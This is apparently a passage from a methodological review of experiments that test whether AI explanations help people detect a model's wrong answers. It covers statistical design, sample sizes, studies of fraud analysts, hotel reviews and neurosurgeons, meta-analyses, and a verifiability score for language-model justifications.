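$$\log\frac{P(y_{ij}=1)}{P(y_{ij}=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{ij}+u_i+v_j,$$

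where $\beta_1$ is the effect of the explanation, $u_i$ reflects how good the person is at catching errors, and $v_j$ reflects how easy the error is to catch.

The term for the case, $v_j$, is easy to forget. Suppose the analysis omits it and the explanation group happens to see more obvious errors. Recruiting more people only makes the estimate of this accidental difference more precise, so a false positive becomes *more* likely, as *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns.

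The food experiment shows how much the term for the person can matter. Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02). The degrees of freedom in their test imply that they treated 24 answers from each of 84 people as 2,016 independent answers. If answers by the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.2. The researchers repeated the experiment and again found a significant effect, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same analysis would have the same fault. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation avoids this problem because it compares each person with themselves.

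### Two studies of fraud detection

Two studies with professional fraud analysts show how several of these choices work together. The first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), involved three analysts who review purchases for a large online retailer. A model scores each purchase for fraud risk. The system approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high scores, and the analysts review the uncertain ones in between.

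The analysts first reviewed 200 purchases using only the purchase data, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 with each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score. The researchers chose the purchases so that half were fraudulent and measured accuracy.

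The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation. The score seemed to make them less accurate, and explanations seemed to offset part of the drop. However, the improvement from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant, and Jesus and colleagues had planned the study to detect differences of 15 points.

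Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the study with the same retailer and analysts, but with purchases the analysts had not seen. The researchers restored the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts refer a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They used 500 purchases per condition and added two placebo explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

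They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money. If $D$ is the value of the legitimate purchases that analysts declined, $F$ the value of the frauds they approved, and $L$ the value of all legitimate purchases, then

$$\text{share of revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\,D+3\,F}{4\,L}.$$

The value of 4 is the sale itself plus expected future business worth three times the sale. Declining a good customer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so the expected loss is $0.5+0.1\times3=0.8$ times the value of the sale. After consulting the analysts, the researchers set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the purchase value.

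| Information shown | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Frauds caught, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per decision, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 |
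| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | Not tested | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | Not tested | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 |

This time the score raised accuracy and made the analysts faster. No explanation significantly improved on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down. The placebos led to about the same loss of revenue as the real explanations. The analysts' own impressions were more favourable. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the method with the largest loss of revenue.

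Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the second study how much each change mattered. They point to the fraud rate, the analysts' expectations and the unequal costs of errors. Some arithmetic on the published figures supports this.

If the analysts in the first study had made errors at the same rates with only 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations, so the data alone would no longer have given the highest accuracy. The analysts also seem to have expected the usual amount of fraud in the artificial sample. With the data alone, they declined about 26% of purchases when half were fraudulent, and 22% when 15% were fraudulent.

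The change of measure mattered because accuracy is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, better than any condition in the second study. But if frauds and legitimate purchases have similar values, it would have lost about 13% of revenue, more than any condition. The score raised accuracy by 6 points, mostly by reducing the number of good purchases declined, so it saved little money.

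Neither change explains why the score reduced accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second, because the reduction remains after adjusting for the fraud rate. The option to refer purchases, the analysts' extra practice or chance could explain the difference.

The two studies disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest in the second paper. In it, they call their conclusions "drastically different" and describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, although Jesus and colleagues, who ran the earlier study, said it was not. Neither study established that adding explanations improves on showing the score alone.

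The second study was also limited, because the 500 purchases in each condition included only about 75 frauds, half as many as in each explanation condition of the first study. It could therefore reliably detect only changes of about 20 percentage points or more in the share of frauds caught. Analysts caught fewer frauds when they saw an explanation, whether real or meaningless, but the study was too small to show whether the real explanations did harm.

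The conditions also came in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so practice could explain some of the differences in speed. The times include an assumed ten minutes for each referral. Referrals fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts saw the score, and that drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that people catch 47% of an AI's wrong answers without an explanation, and that a rise to 57% would justify using one. The researchers accept a 5% chance of a false positive and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. If every judgement were independent, each group would need

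$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.47\times0.53+0.57\times0.43)}{0.10^2}\approx 388$$

judgements of wrong answers. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Now suppose that each participant sees $m=4$ wrong answers, and that judgements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho=0.1$. The number of judgements must grow by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho=1.3,$$

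to about 504, which takes about 126 people per group. Right answers don't count towards this number, however many of them participants judge.

With only 25 people per group, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is 22 or 23 points. Many studies are about this small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a review of user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in which the median number of participants was 20.

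More careful researchers often plan for a "medium" effect, which by convention is half a standard deviation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) aimed for 53 people per group on this basis. In the example here, the standard deviation of people's scores would be about 28 points, so a medium effect would be about 14 points. A study with 53 people per group would have only a 44% chance of detecting the 10-point rise. It is better to base the sample size on the smallest improvement worth having.

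Showing each person more wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but only to a limit. At a correlation of 0.1, a study that shows eight wrong answers instead of four needs about 82 people per group, and no number of wrong answers reduces this below 39. A higher correlation increases the number of people needed. At 0.3, a study with four wrong answers per person needs about 184 people per group. A pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

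Extra comparisons also require more participants. If the researchers compare the explanation group with three other groups and divide the 5% significance level equally between the comparisons, each group needs about 168 people.

A study needs far fewer participants if everyone works both with and without the explanation. If each person sees four wrong answers under each condition, about 87 people are enough in total, compared with 252 in two separate groups. This assumes that the explanation helps everyone about equally and that seeing it does not affect later cases without it. For the neurosurgeons in the screening example, this may be the only realistic design, since a study with separate groups of 20 could detect only differences of about 25 points or more.

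These formulas treat all wrong answers as equally hard to catch. For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the study many times with the planned mixed-effects model and count how often the model detects the effect. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* used this method and arrived at 85 people per group.

### A checklist of design faults

Many of these faults show up in the data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, more detailed displays of an AI's advice led people to agree with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Overall agreement alone would not have shown that the increase extended to wrong advice.

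| Fault | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| No group sees the AI's answer without an explanation | People with the explanation do better than unaided people, but their accuracy is close to the AI's own |
| No placebo group | Confidence or decision time changes, but people catch no more errors |
| No separate figures for right and wrong answers | Acceptance rises, and splitting the data shows that it rose for both |
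| A preference or prediction task stands in for the decision | The favourite explanation is not the one with which people catch the most errors |
| An unrealistic share of wrong outputs | People reject far fewer or far more answers than are wrong, or the ranking of conditions changes at the real error rate |
| Participants don't know the payoffs | People with similar beliefs about an answer make different choices |
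| The measure ignores the real costs of errors | Accepting everything scores as well as the participants do |
| Participants ignore the explanations | Decision times are the same with and without them, and people miss instructions hidden in them |
| Conditions come in a fixed order | Speed or accuracy drifts steadily from the first condition to the last |
| Exclusions differ between groups | One group loses many more people, and the result changes when the analysis includes everyone |
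| The analysis treats repeated answers as independent | The degrees of freedom are close to the number of answers instead of the number of people |
| Too few different cases | The effect disappears when the researcher removes one or two of them |
| Too few people | The confidence interval includes both no effect and an effect large enough to matter |

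## Testing whether explanations help people verify a classifier's decisions

A classifier is an AI model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as low-grade and high-grade tumours. We can measure how well someone verifies its outputs by the share of right outputs they accept, $a_1$, and the share of wrong outputs they accept, $a_0$. A high $a_0$ is overreliance, and a low $a_1$ is underreliance. If an explanation raises both by the same amount, people trust the AI more but are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

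*Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right. A team achieves complementary performance if it is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. A team that is less accurate than the AI alone would make fewer mistakes if the person stopped intervening, although the law or ethics may still require a person to decide.

Most experiments record whether a person's final decision matches the AI's output, but a decision can match without the person having relied on the AI. Suppose someone answers two-choice questions with 70% accuracy, makes errors unrelated to the AI's, and never looks at the AI's answers. They will still agree with 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Including a group without the AI, or recording people's answers before they see the AI's, helps separate reliance from coincidence.

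A person can reason well and still accept a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, distinguishes between judging people's reliance on an AI by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. Someone who accepts an answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time may have followed the best available strategy, even if that answer is wrong.

### When a team can beat both the person and the AI

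In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove two theorems about complementary performance, using the earlier model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or decides alone. The first is that the person and the AI together cannot outperform the better of the two alone if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. The second gives the conditions under which they can, assuming that more plausible explanations make the person more likely to accept the AI's answer.

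If $A$ and $H$ again stand for the accuracy of the AI and of the person alone, and their errors are independent, the team's advantage over the AI is

$$\text{team accuracy}-A=(1-A)(1-a_0)H-A(1-a_1)(1-H).$$

The first term counts the AI's errors that the person rejects and then corrects. The second counts the AI's right answers that the person rejects and replaces with wrong ones. A team that includes the more accurate AI therefore achieves complementary performance when the person corrects more errors than they introduce. If the person is more accurate than the AI, the comparison is with $H$:

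$$\text{team accuracy}-H=A\,a_1(1-H)-(1-A)\,a_0H.$$

The team does better than the person alone when the person accepts a right answer from the classifier that they would have missed, and worse when they accept a wrong answer in place of their own right one.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person 70%. If the person accepts 90% of the AI's answers, regardless of whether those answers are right, then in 100 cases they accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. They decide the other 10 cases alone and get 7 right, for a total of 79 right answers. Accepting more answers this way raises the total towards 80 but never past it.

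Now suppose that an explanation leads the person to accept 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. They accept 76 right answers and 10 wrong ones. They decide the other 14 cases alone and get about 10 right, so the team's accuracy is about 86%. The team would still beat the AI if the person were less discerning, as long as they rejected wrong answers at more than 1.7 times the rate of right ones. Even someone who rejected every wrong answer and no right ones would bring the team to only 94%, because they would get 30% of the rejected cases wrong.

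The 80% limit also assumes that whether the person accepts an answer is unrelated to whether they would have been right alone. Suppose the same person feels sure about half of the cases and is right on 95% of those but only 45% of the rest. They keep their own answer when they feel sure and accept the AI's when they don't. If they accept half of the AI's right answers and half of its wrong ones, acceptance is unrelated to whether the AI is right, but the team is still right 87.5% of the time.

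People can use an AI this way without an explanation, and in an experiment described later in this section, some people said they do this. Jin, Li and Hamarneh's simulation agrees with their theorems, but it cannot test this assumption because the simulated people accept or reject answers on plausibility alone. The first theorem is best read as a limit on what explanations can add when people decide whether to accept an answer based only on its explanation.

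The team's accuracy also depends on whether the person and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. If the person in the example were right on only 40% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and on 77.5% of the others, they would still be right 70% of the time overall. But with the same acceptance rates of 95% and 50%, the team's accuracy would fall from 86% to 83%, because the person would often reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. With only two categories, this problem disappears if the person is confident that the AI is wrong, since only one other answer is left.

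### Deceptive hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports one of the first large experiments on explanations in a real decision task. Participants read reviews of hotels in Chicago and judged whether each was genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers had written the deceptive ones for an earlier study. The AI was a linear classifier that gave each word a weight and classified 87% of the test reviews correctly.

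Each condition had 80 crowd workers. Each worker judged 20 reviews after three practice examples. The heatmap coloured the ten words with the largest weights in the review, with darker shades for larger weights. Another explanation showed the two most similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive.

| Information shown with the review | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
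| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

On their own, people did no better than guessing. The heatmap raised their accuracy by more than 10 percentage points over the AI's answer alone. This is not strong evidence that explanations help, because people did just as well when they saw the AI's accuracy instead of the heatmap, and that figure does not identify which answers are wrong.

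Another condition, in which Lai and Tan showed people a fake heatmap that coloured ten words at random, helps explain the gain. People agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews when they saw the real heatmap and 73.4% when they saw the fake one, both significantly more than when they saw only the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data using their decision-theoretic framework and estimate that, compared with showing the AI's answer alone, adding real heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), random heatmaps by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) and similar reviews by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11).

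A heatmap with no useful content produced about two-thirds of the benefit of a real one. Each published interval compares a heatmap with no heatmap, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't prove that the two heatmaps are equally good. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the advantage of the real heatmap between zero and 6 points, so its content may have helped modestly or not at all.

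Even a real difference in accuracy would not show that people had used the heatmaps' content to spot errors. When the AI is right 87% of the time and there are only two answers, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. If agreement were unrelated to whether the AI was right, agreeing on 78.7% of reviews would give an accuracy of 71.2%, and agreeing on 73.4% would give 67.3%. This 3.9-point gap is slightly larger than the observed difference between real and random heatmaps, so higher agreement could account for the whole advantage.

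The acceptance rates support the same conclusion. With the real heatmap, an accuracy of 72.5% and an agreement rate of 78.7% imply that people agreed with about 79% of the AI's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones, a difference that Lai and Tan report was not statistically significant. People did agree significantly more with right answers than with wrong ones when they saw the random heatmap, but this is hard to attribute to the heatmap's content.

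Heatmaps may have worked by making the AI look competent. Claims about its accuracy had a similar effect, even when they gave people no reason to follow it. In further conditions, Lai and Tan understated the AI's accuracy. People who read that it was only 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a question with two answers, still did significantly better than people who read nothing about its accuracy. Adding that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect.

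People seem to have learned from the highlights. Those who saw highlights without the AI's answer did slightly but significantly better than those who saw only the review. One participant noticed that the deceptive practice review was full of highlighted words like "my", and looked for the same pattern in later reviews. This is useful knowledge about deceptive reviews, but the highlights alone improved accuracy much less than the AI's answer did.

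### When people and the AI are equally accurate

The hotel experiment left little room for complementary performance because people's best result was 74.6%, well below the AI's 87%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that many earlier experiments in favour of explanations had the same limitation. In one on predicting people's income, people were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with help, but the AI was right 75% of the time. The paper lists eight earlier results, and the team didn't beat the AI in any of them.

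Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their experiments had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of logic questions.

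Each task had about 100 people per condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The others also saw one of several explanations:

- For reviews, highlights marked the words that most supported the AI's answer. For logic questions, a short written argument supported it.
- A two-sided version also gave the case for the second most likely answer.
- An adaptive version gave both sides only when the AI's confidence was low.
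- For reviews, another adaptive version used phrases chosen by one of the researchers, who served as the expert.

After each case, participants learned whether their answer was right. In the review tasks, they earned a bonus for each right answer and a larger one for exceeding 90% or 95% accuracy, a level they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

Every team of a person and the AI was more accurate than either alone. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence. With highlights for the AI's answer, accuracy on beer reviews was 88%.

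Separating the AI's right and wrong answers shows why highlights made little difference overall. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, these explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious enough for participants to learn to rely on it less. These comparisons rest on few errors, because everyone in a review task judged the same 50 reviews and the AI was wrong on only eight of them, and on seven questions in the logic task.

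The adaptive explanations seemed to make people disagree with the AI more often when it was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve their final accuracy. People who doubt the AI's answer must still work out the right one. The adaptive explanations also couldn't address the AI's high-confidence mistakes, because they included no counterargument when the AI was confident.

On beer reviews, better-written explanations led more people to find the AI's help useful but did not significantly change their accuracy. Of the participants who saw the expert's adaptive explanations, 70% found the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

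Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two review tasks and estimated that adding an explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, depending on the task and the explanation. None of the eight confidence intervals extended above a gain of 2 points. The intervals therefore rule out large average benefits for these tasks and explanations, which a non-significant result alone would not do. For two-sided highlights on beer reviews, the whole interval was below zero.

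Guo and colleagues also calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each explanation beyond what people's own decisions already revealed. For reviews, the reasoner could learn almost nothing more from any explanation except the one-sided highlights on book reviews. They argue that researchers could have predicted the failure by making this calculation first. For the hotel reviews, real explanations did contain useful information that people lacked, and people improved. This difference fits their account, but random heatmaps also improved accuracy without containing such information. The improvement with real explanations could therefore have come from the information in them or from people agreeing more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

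Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite the experiment by Bansal and colleagues as support for their first theorem, but the results don't fit it well. The explanations mostly failed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, yet every team achieved complementary performance. People could also use other information. The researchers coded 409 participants' descriptions of their strategies. Of these participants, 22% said they used the AI's confidence, and 13% said they followed the AI when they couldn't decide. Following the AI when undecided is the strategy that breaks the theorem's 80% limit in the example above.

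Bansal and colleagues selected unambiguous reviews on which the AI was about as accurate as people. This makes the results a good test of explanations but a poor guide to how often human-AI teams beat the AI alone in practice. In a hospital or bank, the person or the AI may be much more accurate than the other, or both may fail on the same hard cases.

### When people decide before seeing the AI

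In the larger of the two glioma studies described earlier, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*) had 35 neurosurgeons grade 25 MRI scans each, first alone and then with the AI's help. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's grade, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap explaining it. The AI's grade significantly improved their accuracy, but the further gain from the heatmap was not significant.

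The surgeons' final accuracy was almost the same as the AI's 88%. The later analysis by Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggests why. The surgeons' final grade differed from the AI's in 95 of 744 decisions, or about 13%. If the AI was right on 88% of these scans too, the figures imply that surgeons overruled about half of its wrong grades and 7% of its right ones. Because there were about seven times as many right grades as wrong ones, the surgeons introduced almost as many errors as they corrected.

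The estimate is rough, and an 88% success rate would mean that only three of the 25 scans had wrong grades. Three errors are too few to learn much about which kinds of mistake a heatmap exposes, even with 35 surgeons.

The experiment on student dropout by Spillner and colleagues used the same order. The AI's explanations showed how much each fact about a student had counted towards its prediction. One group saw this as coloured highlights in a table, another as a bar chart and a third as text, while a fourth group saw no explanation. People's final accuracy was just below the AI's, so the human-AI team didn't achieve complementary performance.

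The format seemed to matter a great deal, although the three formats showed the same kind of information. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, written text multiplied the odds that they would switch by 6.5 compared with no explanation, and a bar chart multiplied them by 4.9. Highlights had no significant effect. The researchers also compared people by their experience with AI:

| Experience with AI | Explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
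|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some | Text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Some | Bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience whether or not the prediction was right. People with AI experience were more selective with text, but when they saw a bar chart, they switched to wrong predictions more often than to right ones.

These comparisons need caution because Spillner and colleagues collected the data in two rounds. The groups with highlights or no explanation were in the first round, where the researchers set the AI's predictions by hand. The groups with text and bar charts were in the second, where a trained model made the predictions. The two AIs may have made different mistakes, some harder to spot than others. The researchers also explored the data after their original plan failed and did not test the differences in the table for significance.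 The experiment is a reason to test whether text persuades inexperienced users too easily, but it can't establish how large the effect is.

### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only by letting people verify the AI's answer, which would account for these disappointing results. An AI can reason in an understandable way and still be wrong, so showing how it reached its answer isn't enough.

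The experiments fit this account fairly well. Highlighting "my" in a hotel review shows that the word counted towards the AI's answer, but the reader still can't tell whether the writer stayed at the hotel. In a beer review, the reader can check the AI's answer by reading the review. Some participants said that the highlights helped them read faster, but participants took only around 17 seconds per review, so the highlights could save only seconds.

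Finding the way out of a maze can take a long time, but if the AI highlights its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs into a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes in five experiments with 731 people in total. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain by checking, and that overreliance often results from this calculation.

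Under the payoffs used earlier, accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 3, and rejecting it means no loss. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person who could identify every wrong answer by checking would gain $0.2\times 3=0.6$ per case. Checking is worthwhile if the effort matters less to them than that gain. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing that effort. It will make little difference if the task is already easy, or if understanding the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem.

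Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the parts of this calculation. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, since following a highlighted route was then much less work than finding one. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much money people could earn by being right. These results show that explanations can help people catch an AI's errors, and suggest that some earlier explanations failed to help because they did not make checking easy enough. However, mazes are an unusually favourable case because people can check an answer by following the route to the exit. Medical diagnosis has no comparably simple check, and Fok and Weld think the same is true of most tasks.

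Guo and colleagues object that verifiability is too narrow a requirement, because knowing an AI's general accuracy can help people decide how far to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any particular answer. The hotel experiment partly supports this objection. Telling people that the AI was 87% accurate raised their own accuracy from 61.9% to 74.6%, although it didn't help them check any particular review. The beer experiment is a better example, because people who saw the AI's confidence did better than both the AI and people working alone.

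Fok and Weld could reply that their claim is about explanations, and that neither an accuracy figure nor a confidence score explains anything. This would defend their claim but leave open whether an explanation can help only by allowing verification. A heatmap might remind a surgeon of a relevant feature without settling the grade, or help them judge whether the case is a kind the AI handles well. The experiments so far give little evidence that heatmaps help in these ways. An experiment could test whether verification is the only benefit by comparing explanations that contain equally useful information but differ in how easily people can use them to check the answer.

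### Meta-analyses

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) statistically combined the results of many experiments. They found that people who had an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people working alone. But measuring the utility of the explanations themselves requires a comparison with people who had only the predictions, and there they found no effect.

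The largest synthesis is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It includes 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies. An effect size is one measured difference between conditions, so an experiment with several conditions or tasks can supply many. Effect sizes from the same experiment often share participants, cases or an AI model, so these 370 provide much less independent evidence than 370 experiments would.

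On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

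About half of the experiments provided explanations, and their results were not significantly better than those of the other experiments. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because researchers may have added explanations to harder tasks or less accurate models. It also combines very different explanations, such as a highlighted route through a maze and a heatmap on a hotel review, so the average effect could be near zero even if a few kinds help people verify answers.

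## Testing whether explanations help people verify a language model's answers

The larger of these meta-analyses stops at June 2023, so it covers few explanations written by chatbots. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the text a chatbot adds to its answer describes why the answer is correct, which may have little to do with why the model gave it. When the answer is wrong, the same model has usually also written the argument for it.

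Developers tune language models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so a model can give a polished explanation for a wrong answer. But readers can check an explanation by redoing a calculation or looking up a quotation, and a derivation that ends in a wrong answer normally contains at least one faulty step. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on how often readers find the fault and how often they accept a wrong answer because the text is convincing.

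### A score for how well justifications expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score called *balanced verifiability*. A rater, who can be a person or another AI model, judges whether an answer is right. One judgement uses only the question and the answer, and another also uses the justification. Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the judgement without the justification is correct, and $c_j$ be 1 if the judgement with it is correct. The values of $G$ and $c_0$ sort the answers into four cells, and the score is the average over the cells of how often raters judge correctly with the justification:

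$$v_{\text{bal}}=\frac14\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}P(c_j=1\mid G=g,\ c_0=k).$$

| Answer | Judgement without the justification | Effect of a good justification | Result for a rater who accepts everything | Result for a rater who ignores the justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | Exposes the error | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected | Leaves the error visible | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Rejected | Removes a mistaken doubt | 1 | 0 |
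| Right | Accepted | Raises no mistaken doubt | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer makes 90 correct judgements but scores only 0.5. This is because each cell counts for a quarter of the score regardless of how many answers it holds, so the 10 wrong answers count as much as the 90 right ones.

A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justification helped, because raters are inconsistent. Someone who misjudged an answer by accident may judge it correctly the second time without any new information. If a rater were right 80% of the time and made mistakes purely by chance, the first judgement would not predict the second, and the rater would score 0.8 even without a justification.

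Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge a language model's answers to 40 competition-level maths problems, half of which the model had got wrong. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They had no scratch paper and at most four minutes per answer. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. This difference of about four judgements out of 152 could easily be chance, but the experiment gives no evidence that the justifications helped.

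The researchers used quick judgements by AI models to sort the problems and spread them evenly over the four cells. The students' 80.9% is therefore close to a balanced score of 0.81. This is well above 0.5, but the students did at least as well on the same mix of problems without reading any justification.

For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues replaced people with three small AI models and checked how well these agreed with the students. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.50 with justifications and 0.48 without them if the models could reason before judging. Zhu and colleagues call this high agreement, but most researchers would call a kappa of 0.5 moderate. The results below are reasonable evidence of what a careful reader could detect, but weaker evidence of what people actually detect.

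### Whether more accurate models are easier to check

Zhu and colleagues scored seven language models on mathematics and factual questions. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores. These are the results for five of them on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH500):

| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K | Balanced verifiability, GSM8K | Accuracy, MATH500 | Balanced verifiability, MATH500 |
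|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.76 | 32.9% | 0.77 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.79 | 48.8% | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.57 | 98.5% | 0.57 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.64 | 90.3% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.65 | 98.0% | 0.52 |

The losses occurred on wrong answers. On the word problems, justifications exposed 47% of the OLMo2-7B errors that raters had missed when they saw only the answer, but only 7% of DeepSeek-V3's. Llama4-Maverick was an exception on MATH500, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest score of all seven models.

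The pattern doesn't show that stronger models write more deceptive justifications. A model that is right 98.5% of the time makes about three mistakes in 200 questions, and those are probably the hardest to spot (or, in some cases, faults in the answer key). Separating the quality of the writing from the difficulty of the error would require comparing two models' justifications for the same mistake. The cause may not matter much to users, though, since either way a strong model's justification is less likely than a weaker model's to help them notice a wrong answer.

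The researchers also followed two small models through the stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot. They conclude that these stages greatly improve accuracy but leave verifiability roughly unchanged. However, their tables show that the verifiability score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the raw model and the finished chatbot in all eight comparisons. The improvement came from right answers, which raters accepted more often as the justifications got better. Results for wrong answers changed little on average. In six of the eight comparisons, the stage that trains the model towards answers people prefer made raters worse at catching errors they had first missed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this stage makes the signs of a mistake harder to see.

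### Rewriting a justification to reveal its faults

If polished writing hides errors, rewriting it might reveal them. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the justification for each answer without changing the answer itself. This makes the comparison cleaner because the errors stay the same.

Changing the style of the justifications helped little. Numbered steps, formal prose and a shorter version without repetition each lowered the score on grade-school problems for all three models tested. Rewriting a model's least confident justifications to sound unsure didn't help much either. The best gain was usually below 0.02, and hedging every justification often worked as well as hedging only the least confident ones, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

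Two methods did better, and both bring in information that the original justification lacked:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase.** A model compares the justification with several other attempts at the same question and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the justification so that the doubtful steps are visible. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics, but did not reliably help with factual questions.
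- **Oracle-rephrase.** One model splits the justification into separate claims. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the rewritten text carries a visible note beside each doubtful claim. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the subject matter. Separate attempts at a calculation tend to disagree when one contains a mistake, but a reader cannot tell a false statement about history from a true one without looking it up.

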